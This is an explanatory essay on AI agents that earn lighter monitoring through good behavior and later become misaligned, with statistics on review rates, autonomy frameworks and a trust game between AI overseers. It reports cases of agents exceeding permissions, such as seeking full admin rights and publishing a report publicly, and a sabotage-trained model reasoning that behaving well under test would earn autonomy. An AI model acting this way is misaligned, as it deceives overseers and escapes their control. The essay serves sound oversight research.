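# When a well-behaved AI agent earns lighter monitoring and later becomes misaligned

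## Monitoring, trust and misalignment in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it take actions. The model by itself only takes in text and produces text. In an agent, surrounding software treats part of that text as commands, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message. The software carries out each command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next one. This cycle can continue for hours. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and that operate and take actions in an environment.

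People often monitor an AI agent closely at first and less closely once it has behaved well for a while. This is reasonable as long as the agent stays the way it was when it earned the lighter monitoring. An agent's *configuration* is everything that shapes its behavior at a given time: the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. Any of these can change while the agent keeps the same name, login and permissions.

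### Why operators monitor agents, and why they cannot examine everything

AI agents need monitoring because they directly affect their environment and the systems they connect to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, identifies these direct effects as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), gives the everyday examples of updating a customer database and making a payment.

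Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes less ordinary cases from inside the company, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. When the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both attempts.

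Both look like clumsy ways of finishing a job. A *misaligned* agent, by contrast, is disposed to pursue aims that the people responsible for it would reject. Monitoring has to deal with blunders and misalignment, and a reviewer who finds a deleted database often cannot tell from the deletion alone which one caused it.

Testing before release cannot replace monitoring. Developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that someone has to assess an agent's actions while it runs, since some are hard or impossible to undo.

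The obvious safeguard is to have a person check everything an agent does. Claude Code started close to that, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By default, it asked the user to approve every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents in general can work at superhuman speed and scale, and that the work of overseeing them can undermine the reason for using them. Meeting even a modest standard can take a lot of labor. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

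Oversight is limited by reviewers' attention as well as by money. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions go to a human reviewer. One sends five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. The second guard's reviewer gets tired and lets bad actions through, even though that guard looks more cautious. In the paper's demonstration, safety was highest when the guard sent only some of the actions to the reviewer.

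An experiment that Anthropic commissioned supports the same conclusion. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one ordinary permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The refusal rate was 13.6% overall, about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

Two quantities describe how closely people watch an agent. The *review rate*, written q, is the share of its actions that a person or another system examines. The *catch rate*, written d, is the chance that a harmful action is recognized as harmful when it is examined. Review uncovers a harmful action only if the action is both examined and recognized. The fatigue results show that the two quantities are not independent, because an operator who raises q toward 100% with the same few reviewers may lower d.

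An operator knows q or can look it up. The catch rate, d, is harder to know because the harmful actions that reviewers miss do not appear in the statistics. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the actions awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers notice. Asking reviewers how well they are doing would not work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as risky. When several people labeled the same 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any single value of d therefore depends on a partly disputed judgment about what the reviewers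 should have caught.

### Four relaxations

A *relaxation* is any reduction in oversight granted because an agent has behaved well. Official guidance now recommends relaxations. The human oversight principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows operators to loosen approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Individual users also loosen their oversight without following any policy. Relaxations take four forms.

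The simplest form of lighter monitoring is a lower review rate. For example, reviewers who used to read every change a coding agent made now read only a sample. The agent's powers stay the same, but the operator knows less about how it uses them.

The operator can also require fewer human approvals. Because approval comes before an action, it can prevent harm that a later review could only discover. Operators rarely drop all approvals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to an automated policy and requiring human approval for those that are irreversible, novel or high-impact.

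However, reducing human approvals doesn't always relax oversight. Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, arguing that the check works better than people do, since it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. This change replaced one kind of oversight with another and had little to do with the agent's record of good behavior.

An *autonomy level* is a defined set of actions that an agent may take without asking, so raising it permits a whole class of actions at once, such as everything up to and including the release of new code to customers. Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels by the user's role. At the lowest, the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes the top two as "approver", where the agent turns to the user only in specified risky situations,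 and "observer", where the user can only monitor.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Designers can still require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step. A high level of autonomy is therefore something people choose to give an agent and can take back.

The last relaxation is promotion to a *monitor role*, in which the agent checks other agents' actions and reports or blocks harmful ones. This relaxes control because the operator stops treating the agent as something to check and relies on it to check others. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and warn that people may then struggle to verify the oversight system itself. The other relaxations loosen control over one agent, but if a monitor becomes misaligned, control also loosens over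 every agent it watches.

### Three agents with the same clean record

Suppose three coding agents have each worked under full review for six months, and reviewers have found nothing wrong with any of them. Their operators relax oversight on the same day.

One of them is a *steady agent*, which fixed bugs honestly while people watched and continues to do so after monitoring is relaxed. Lighter monitoring of this agent saves the reviewers' time, and the operator loses nothing. Any remedy for the other two cases has to be judged partly by what the operator would lose by applying it to a steady agent.

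Another is a *pretender*, whose aims were bad from the start and which behaved well because people were watching. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares the problem to that of King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how much his daughters loved him, when they knew he was evaluating them.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) recorded a small example of such reasoning in a model they had trained to sabotage their company, Anthropic. The model refused an unauthorized request after considering that the situation might be a test, and that refusing might build trust and bring it more autonomy later.

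The remaining agent is a *later-misaligned agent*. Its good behavior was genuine while it earned trust, but its disposition changed afterwards. For example, an operator satisfied with the half-year record might let the agent release code without asking. Two months later, a model update or something that has built up in the agent's memory could leave it with aims the operator would reject. It could still release code without asking, even though in effect a different agent earned that permission.

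### Why vetting at promotion is not enough

Most of the attention has gone to agents that pretend to be aligned, and the natural defense against them is to look harder for hidden aims before promoting an agent. Some evidence suggests this can work. Treutlein and colleagues gave an auditor five models, three trained to sabotage and two benign. With the help of an automated auditing agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.

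That was an easy version of the task, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Even so, the automated agent found only one of the three on its own, and the human found the other two by reading individual transcripts. A model that was actually pretending to be aligned would be harder to catch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become more likely to tell test settings from real use. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was unsure whether current assessments alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

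Better methods could reduce these problems, but they do not help at the moment of promotion if the agent becomes misaligned later. A perfect audit, one that reads an agent's dispositions without error, would find a pretender's hidden aim. If the same audit were run on an agent that will become misaligned two months later, it would correctly find a well-behaved agent, because the misaligned aim does not exist yet. The audit might detect a tendency to change under certain conditions, but that is a forecast, which is much harder to establish than the agent's present aims.

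The useful evidence therefore appears after the promotion, when the operator has just started collecting less of it. People then review fewer of the changed agent's actions and, because fewer actions need approval, have fewer chances to stop one.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds the same gap in how AI companies assess their own models. Companies commonly measure the risk with tests before deployment, but an AI that "genuinely starts out with largely benign motivations" can develop dangerous ones during use. Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos model discusses this possibility, but the essay criticizes the report's overall assessment for treating the model's motivations at the start of deployment as representative of its motivations throughout.

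The official guidance, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommends giving agents more autonomy as they demonstrate reliability. Under a separate principle, it warns that an agent in operation may stop behaving as it did when it was approved, and calls for continuous monitoring to detect this. It does not connect the two recommendations. Its controls are meant for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and it explicitly leaves aside agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals.

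Researchers still dispute how likely such a change is. Redwood Research's essay calls the spread of misalignment during use the most plausible near-term route to AIs that are consistently and adversarially misaligned, but says it was still quite unlikely in the models of the time, which were poor at stealth and long-term planning. It predicts that the risk will rise as those abilities improve. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the broader idea that an initially aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications. They concluded that this is probably false of current agents and left the question open for more powerful ones.

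Neither judgment makes the case safe to ignore. An operator who relaxes oversight is relying on the agent to keep behaving well from then on, and even a small chance each week that the agent changes adds up over many weeks.

### The running example

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a coding agent that takes 1,000 consequential actions a week. These are actions with effects outside the agent's own workspace, such as merging code into a shared product, altering a database or changing who has access to a system. For 26 weeks, reviewers examine every consequential action (q = 1) and find none harmful. The company then lowers the review rate to 5% (q = 0.05).

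Reviewers recognize half of the harmful actions they examine, so d = 0.5. This rate is far higher than that of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment and well below that of the automated check. It stays constant, although real reviewers' rates vary. In the first 26 weeks, reviewers examined everything but would have recognized only half of any harmful actions.

The company updated the agent six times during the 26 weeks. Each update changed the configuration, so the clean record covers several versions of the agent.

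The *change rate*, λ (lambda), also matters. It is the chance, per action or per week, that a well-behaved agent becomes misaligned, and the company does not know it.

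## How well-behaved agents come to be watched less

The company in the running example explicitly decided to lower its review rate, but monitoring often loosens without such a decision. People get used to an agent, read its requests less carefully, and eventually turn off the approval prompts.

### Relaxation by habit

Some of the best data on how people's oversight of agents changes with experience comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some from Claude Code and some from the public API, which other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. Only the Claude Code data could show changes in oversight, because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the interactions, so Claude itself made the classifications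 that needed judgment, such as how complex a task was.

Users could turn off Claude Code's default approval requests by switching to full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust accumulates steadily. It also suggests that the rise may occur because new users start with a setting they don't like and take a while to change it. And people who reach 750 sessions are heavy users, some of whom may have been permissive from the start. The curve probably reflects all of these, and we can't tell from it how much of the rise the agent's good behavior caused.

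The same users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversee the agent differently. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight depends on being in a position to intervene, and a law requiring human approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

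This argument has some merit. Users have to watch an agent at least some of the time to interrupt it, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that the approvals people give up had little value. But a 9% interruption rate doesn't show whether users were watching during the other 91% of turns. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely they watch. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

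People interrupt agents mostly to keep the work on track, so interruptions are weaker evidence that anyone is checking for harm. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In that survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

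Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer review or other safeguards, and found no sign that they do. They compared autonomy in each of 11 kinds of development work with how often people approved each of seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairings, more autonomy went with less scrutiny. None of the pairings between autonomy and the use of other safeguards was significant. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent the profession, but the results are evidence against the idea that oversight merely changes form. Experienced users probably do oversee agents differently, but also examine fewer of the actions that could do damage.

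Newer figures from Claude Code suggest that the habit has spread. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence, since most requests are probably harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they can push back when they have something substantial to read. Many no longer read individual requests. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. As of June, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs that can execute any code, which makes them nearly as broad as a rule allowing everything. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its automated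 check, but they are consistent with other findings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents working on file systems, counted automatic approval as a factor in 80 of 290 reports and attributed it to frequent, uninformative requests.

People may watch an agent less because they have come to trust it or because they are tired of checking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, which means good performance had earned it lighter monitoring. A similar share (33.6%) had become less careful about permission requests over time, but familiarity and the number of requests are enough to explain that. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions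 at first, noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver something, planned to read nothing and just test the result.

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Some researchers have proposed tools that use a user's past decisions to learn when to ask for approval again. If the user approved actions only because they were tired, such a tool could learn to stop asking about similar actions.

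The agent's record may not be the main influence on how much freedom it gets. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also less strict than the others: 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how much they approve.

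### Relaxation by rule

A rule can at least require someone to review an agent's record before loosening control. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that issues security guidance, is a detailed example. It defines four levels of autonomy for agents, named after human jobs.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum time before promotion |
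|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | Oversee continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions | Approve every action | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Carry out approved types of action | Receive a notice afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Act on its own within a domain | Oversee strategy and handle edge cases | None (top level) |

To be promoted, an agent must pass five gates, however long it has been at its current level. The gates cover performance, security, business value, incidents and formal approval, and they get harder at higher levels. To become a Senior, an agent needs accuracy above 95% and must pass penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system. To become a Principal, it needs accuracy above 99%, further adversarial testing and the approval of a risk committee. Every promotion requires that the agent has had no critical incidents at its current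 level.

The minimum times to reach the top level add up to 14 weeks. The coding agent in the running example has 26 clean weeks, almost twice that.

The Claude Code figures show a weakness in one of the promotion criteria. A Junior agent can be promoted only if people have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations over four weeks, and reviewers who approve 97% of what they see will let almost any agent meet that requirement. The acceptance rate would be more informative if reviewers treated recommendations as Claude Code's users treat plans, since a group that rejects 39% of what it sees is evidently reading it. The framework's security tests are a useful second check because they don't depend on reviewers' willingness to reject anything, but habitual approval can still contribute directly to a formal promotion.

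The framework also automatically demotes a Principal agent after any significant incident, and its general requirements for handling incidents include falling back to a lower autonomy level when problems occur. The published description gives waiting times and percentages for promotion, but it doesn't define a significant incident or specify how far the agent is demoted. A later article, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, describes explicit demotion gates at every level. The Alliance has since built the framework into a broader scheme for governing agents, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which it released for open peer review in June.

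There is little evidence that the scheme works in practice. The framework's author, whose company sells help with adopting it, describes a healthcare IT team that started an agent on read-only access and promoted it to Junior after two weeks. People soon approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The account ends with a human still approving every action, so it provides no evidence about the promotions that remove human approval.

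*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a more mechanical version. Software scores the agent from 0 to 100 on the accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency of its latest 50 actions. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, the lowest of which lets it only read and list things. An agent that scores 91 or above reaches the highest tier, where it has full access and people audit its actions only afterwards.

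To move up a tier, the agent must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for all 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its current tier, or when safety alone drops below a fixed floor. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching repeatedly between tiers.

The 50-action window can pass quickly, although AWS calls this slow promotion. The agent in the running example takes 1,000 consequential actions a week, so it would fill the window in two hours if it worked a 40-hour week. The Cloud Security Alliance would make it wait at least two weeks for its first promotion. The AWS design also shares the weakness in the acceptance criterion, because operators who stop rejecting the agent's proposals out of fatigue raise the cap on its safety score. If they reject 30% of proposals, the score can't exceed 70.

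AI developers apply the same principle to whole families of models. In *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to think and act, the company commits to giving Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It expects to widen what AIs may do on their own step by step, as confidence in their values and behavior improves. Anthropic considers giving AIs high-stakes power that nobody could take back a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution. The document sets a general direction but doesn't specify levels and waiting times, as the Cloud Security Alliance's framework does.

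### AI overseers relax too

Anthropic's automated check judges each action by a fixed procedure, and its catch rate stays steady however long a session lasts. An AI agent that remembers its colleagues and decides for itself when to check them behaves more like a person, so handing the checking to such an agent may not solve the problem of habit.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) used a game to measure how well-behaved agents come to be watched less. Four agents, A to D, are locked in a room and need a four-part password to escape. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent gets one puzzle. An agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer to the other puzzles, but not the answer itself.

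In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins, and one that dies scores nothing. Checking a teammate's answer therefore lowers the score an agent can earn, but trusting a wrong answer can get it killed.

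Agents A, B and C ran on the language model under test. D followed a script, so Chen could decide when it gave right or wrong answers. The other agents had to infer D's mistakes from conflicting endorsements or the death of a volunteer.

A cautious model might check a lot regardless of what its teammates have done, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but carried nothing over to the next. The version with memory kept a running summary of past games. If it checked less than the memoryless version, the difference came from what it remembered.

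The table gives the average number of checks per game. The memoryless column and the last column include only games in which D answered correctly.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
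| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. No one had told the models to check less. One Opus agent justified its decision by citing a run of earlier games in which everyone had escaped in a single round.

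The good record seems to have earned lighter checking for the whole team, although Chen interprets the drop as trust in a proven partner. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only about 7% of its checks at D, or roughly one check every five games, so nearly all of its reduction must have come from checking the other teammates less. Those teammates were copies of itself.

Chen then made D fail. In the version closest to a later-misaligned agent, D answered correctly for three games, gave wrong answers in the next two, and was reliable again afterwards. The errors were scripted and didn't come from a change in D's aims. Opus's checks rose from 1.33 to 2.51 per game, and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. These averages understate the reaction because they cover all the games in which D was right, including the three before it failed. Even so, both models checked only about half as much as their memoryless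 versions, which knew nothing about D.

A failure in the first game mostly kept trust from forming rather than reducing it, because there was none yet to lose. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as much as if it had no memory, Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect partner, and Opus and GPT-5.1 fell in between.

The models also differed in which agents they checked. After the early failure, the share of checks aimed at D rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

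Models began checking a partner with a clean record less within a few games, but trust returned more slowly after a failure. Checking eased as D kept answering correctly, but for most models it didn't return to its low point within the eleven games. The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but 24% when D failed in games one and five, even though the latest failure was more recent. Chen suggests that the running summary reduces two failures in a row to the conclusion that D is unreliable, while scattered failures rarely form such a clear pattern. An overseer like this would be slow to react to occasional harm.

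Chen concludes that compulsory checking is not a safety policy wherever delay does harm. In Chen's game, Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to checking everything all the time, and it had the lowest score in every condition. In the games with failures, its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Ninety-nine percent of its agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password.

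The game supports only a weaker conclusion. Under its rules, hesitation leads to death and every check lowers the score, so decisive agents have an advantage. If a wrong password had killed the whole team, heavy checking might have been worthwhile. Flash was also one of the two smaller models, and its indecision may have had the same cause as its constant checking. To test whether the checking itself was harmful, Chen would have had to make a single model check more and see whether it did worse. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures, and the puzzles were one- and two-digit arithmetic. The experiment does show that several capable models, left to decide for themselves, check much less once their teammates have a good record.

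### What an operator can take back

A rule that relaxes monitoring leaves a record. In the AWS design, a database holds each agent's current tier and its history. Promotion removes a restriction that blocks the agent from writing, deleting or running things, and demotion puts the same restriction back. An operator who becomes worried about an agent can see what freedom it has, when it gained that freedom and which restrictions to restore.

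The permissions that Claude Code's users grant are harder to manage. A user can delete a line in a settings file that allows all Python commands, but the line records only what the agent may do, not the behavior that persuaded the user to add it. It stays in effect after that behavior changes. Anthropic's automated check ignores the broadest of these lines while it is running, but they remain in the file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. People also lose track of what they have allowed. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

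An AI overseer like those in Chen's game stores the habit in its running summary. Deleting the summary should return checking to the level of an overseer without memory, although Chen didn't try this partway through a run. The deletion would also erase whatever the overseer had learned about agents that deserved suspicion.

Changes in human habits leave the least evidence. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit what their agents do. Suppose the reviewers in the running example had begun to skim in the tenth week, before the company changed its policy. The company's records would still show a review rate of 100% up to week 26. If the company later lost confidence in the agent, it could cancel the cut to 5% and return to full review, but the reviewers would still be skimming.

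## What a clean record shows about the future

Suppose the reviewers in the running example had carefully examined all 26,000 consequential actions and found nothing harmful. From that record, the company could estimate fairly precisely how safe the agent will be next month if the agent stays the same, but only very roughly if it might change.

### The rule of three

A clean record limits how often an agent plausibly does harm, but it doesn't prove that the agent never does, because an agent that rarely does harm can also pass a limited number of checks. Suppose each action has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others, and reviewers recognize every harmful action. The chance that n actions in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate of harm, the record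 would include at least one harmful action more than 95% of the time.

The bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, the bound is about 1%.

The reviewers in the running example recognize only half of the harmful actions they examine (d = 0.5), so the rule bounds d × p. That bound is 3 / 26,000, or 0.0115%. Dividing it by 0.5 gives a bound on p of 0.023%, or about one action in 4,300. At 1,000 actions a week, the agent could still be doing something harmful about every four weeks. If the company's reviewers did only as well as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment (d = 0.136), the bound on p would rise to 0.085%.

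This is still strong evidence. With d = 0.5, an agent that did harm in one action in 1,000 would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of finishing the half-year with a clean record. The company can practically rule out that its agent did harm that often, and the evidence comes from real work rather than tests.

The calculation treats the 26,000 actions as separate trials, although an agent may take hundreds of similar actions in a row on the same task. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that tests are independent. At first the doubt makes little difference. As clean results accumulate, an assessor who assumes independence approaches certainty that the failure rate is below the target, while one who doesn't may eventually become less confident, because a very long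 streak may only show that the results are correlated. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this reversal doesn't occur if the system might have no faults at all, since a faultless system would explain a streak of any length. The paper's example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which, unlike a language model, can be simple enough for that to be plausible.

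The bound also depends on p staying the same in the future. The agent must be the same one next month as last month, and it must be doing the same kind of work. None of the 26,000 observations tests whether that will be true.

### How far past safety reaches

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plant software faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing. The observer should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to the program running for another s hours without failing. This probability is one half when s equals t, so even odds of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of failure-free testing. For the coding agent, the same formula gives even odds that another 26 weeks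 of full review would find nothing.

People usually have some opinion about a system before they put it to work. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much a limited opinion adds. In the simplest version of their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor gives only the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. The method is called conservative because it assumes the worst about the remaining possibilities, which is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause an accident in the period ahead.

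The result is a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that the assessor can expect to be free of accidents at a chosen level of confidence. It is a multiple of past operation, and the multiple depends heavily on how sure the assessor had reason to be at the start that the system had no dangerous faults. An assessor who was 90% sure can be about 94% confident of safe operation for five times as long as the system has already run. One who was only 50% sure can be 95% confident for a fifth as long as it has run.

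For the coding agent, five times 26 weeks would be 130 weeks, or two and a half years. But reviewers who recognize only half of the harmful actions need twice as long to gather the same evidence, which halves the horizon to 65 weeks. The horizon also measures operating time rather than calendar time, so a company that runs more copies of the agent reaches the end of it sooner. Bishop and colleagues calculate that for a fleet of vehicles that grows at a steady rate, the multiple of five shrinks to about 1.45 in calendar time.

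They say the model is certain to hold only if neither the system nor its use changes. It fits self-driving vehicles that do well-understood jobs in a mine or factory and whose operators avoid changing them. Consumer cars are upgraded often, so for them it applies only between upgrades, unless the manufacturer can show convincingly that the upgrades don't reduce safety. The coding agent is more like the consumer car, since at its current pace the company would update the agent about 15 times in those 65 weeks.

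### Counting updates instead of actions

The number of clean actions is weak evidence about whether the next update will go wrong. The relevant evidence is the agent's six past updates, since the company found no harm after any of them. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. If 39% of updates made the agent harmful, the company would still see six good ones in a row about 5% of the time.

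Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. If every possible success rate is treated as equally likely at the start, the chance of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Six good updates give 7/8, so the chance that the company's next update is bad is 1 in 8. The chance that its next six updates will all be harmless is 7 in 13, or about 54%. Littlewood and Strigini applied the same rule to a software development method that had always worked before, and concluded that a short run of successes leaves a significant chance of failure next time.

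Few people would expect one update in eight to make an agent misaligned. Laplace's rule assumes even odds before the first update, and a developer that tests its updates has good reason to start lower. But six observations can't do much to correct any starting assumption, so an operator who feels sure about the next update is relying mainly on something else, such as the developer's tests.

The 0.023% is an upper bound on how often an unchanged agent does harm, and the 39% is an upper bound on how often an update produces a harmful agent. Another 100,000 clean actions under full review, with no update, would lower the first bound to about 0.005% but leave the second unchanged.

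The count of six good updates is uncertain, because the company might have missed a bad one. The original agent and its six updates make seven versions, which took about 3,700 actions each if they were in use for equal lengths of time. A version that did harm once in 5,000 actions would have had about a 69% chance of reaching the next update without the company finding any harm. Agents can also change between updates, and the company has no count of those changes.

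The version now in use has taken only 3,700 actions. Based on those alone, the upper bound on the share of its actions that are harmful is 0.16%, seven times the bound for the whole record. The company can calculate this only if its log shows which version took each action. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe such a log for a self-driving car's safety monitor. It stores the software version and driving conditions with every decision, so an assessor can count only the decisions that one version made in one set of conditions. They also show that logs with too little detail can lead even cautious assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, although the detail missing in their analysis is the type of failure, not the version.

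### Using evidence from earlier versions

Throwing away the record of earlier versions at every update would be wasteful. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 comes close to requiring this, since it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers this too strict. It acknowledges that even a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but says this is rare, so the old evidence is only a little less relevant after a change. The main difficulty is estimating how much relevance the evidence loses.

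*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a worst case for a new system that has not yet run. If an assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p, and has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − p) × c. With 95% confidence, this comes to 5% even if the old system never fails, because the new one might fail every time. A few clean runs would rule out a replacement that bad. Still, the formula shows that once the old record is good, doubt about the change matters far more than further improvement in the record.

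Littlewood and colleagues found that using what the old version's record showed as the starting opinion about the new version is too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be better. Suppose an old program was equally likely to never fail or to always fail. Someone who assumed the same about its replacement would conclude from one clean run that the replacement never fails. But the developers may have turned a program that always failed into one that fails once in a thousand runs, and a single clean run is hardly evidence against that.

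*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much less a safety record counts after conditions change. An autonomous vehicle has driven safely in winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. When the vehicle already had 200 clean summer scenarios, adding a thousand winter ones raised the assessor's confidence that it met its safety target from 84.4% to 89.9%, and more winter driving would have added little.

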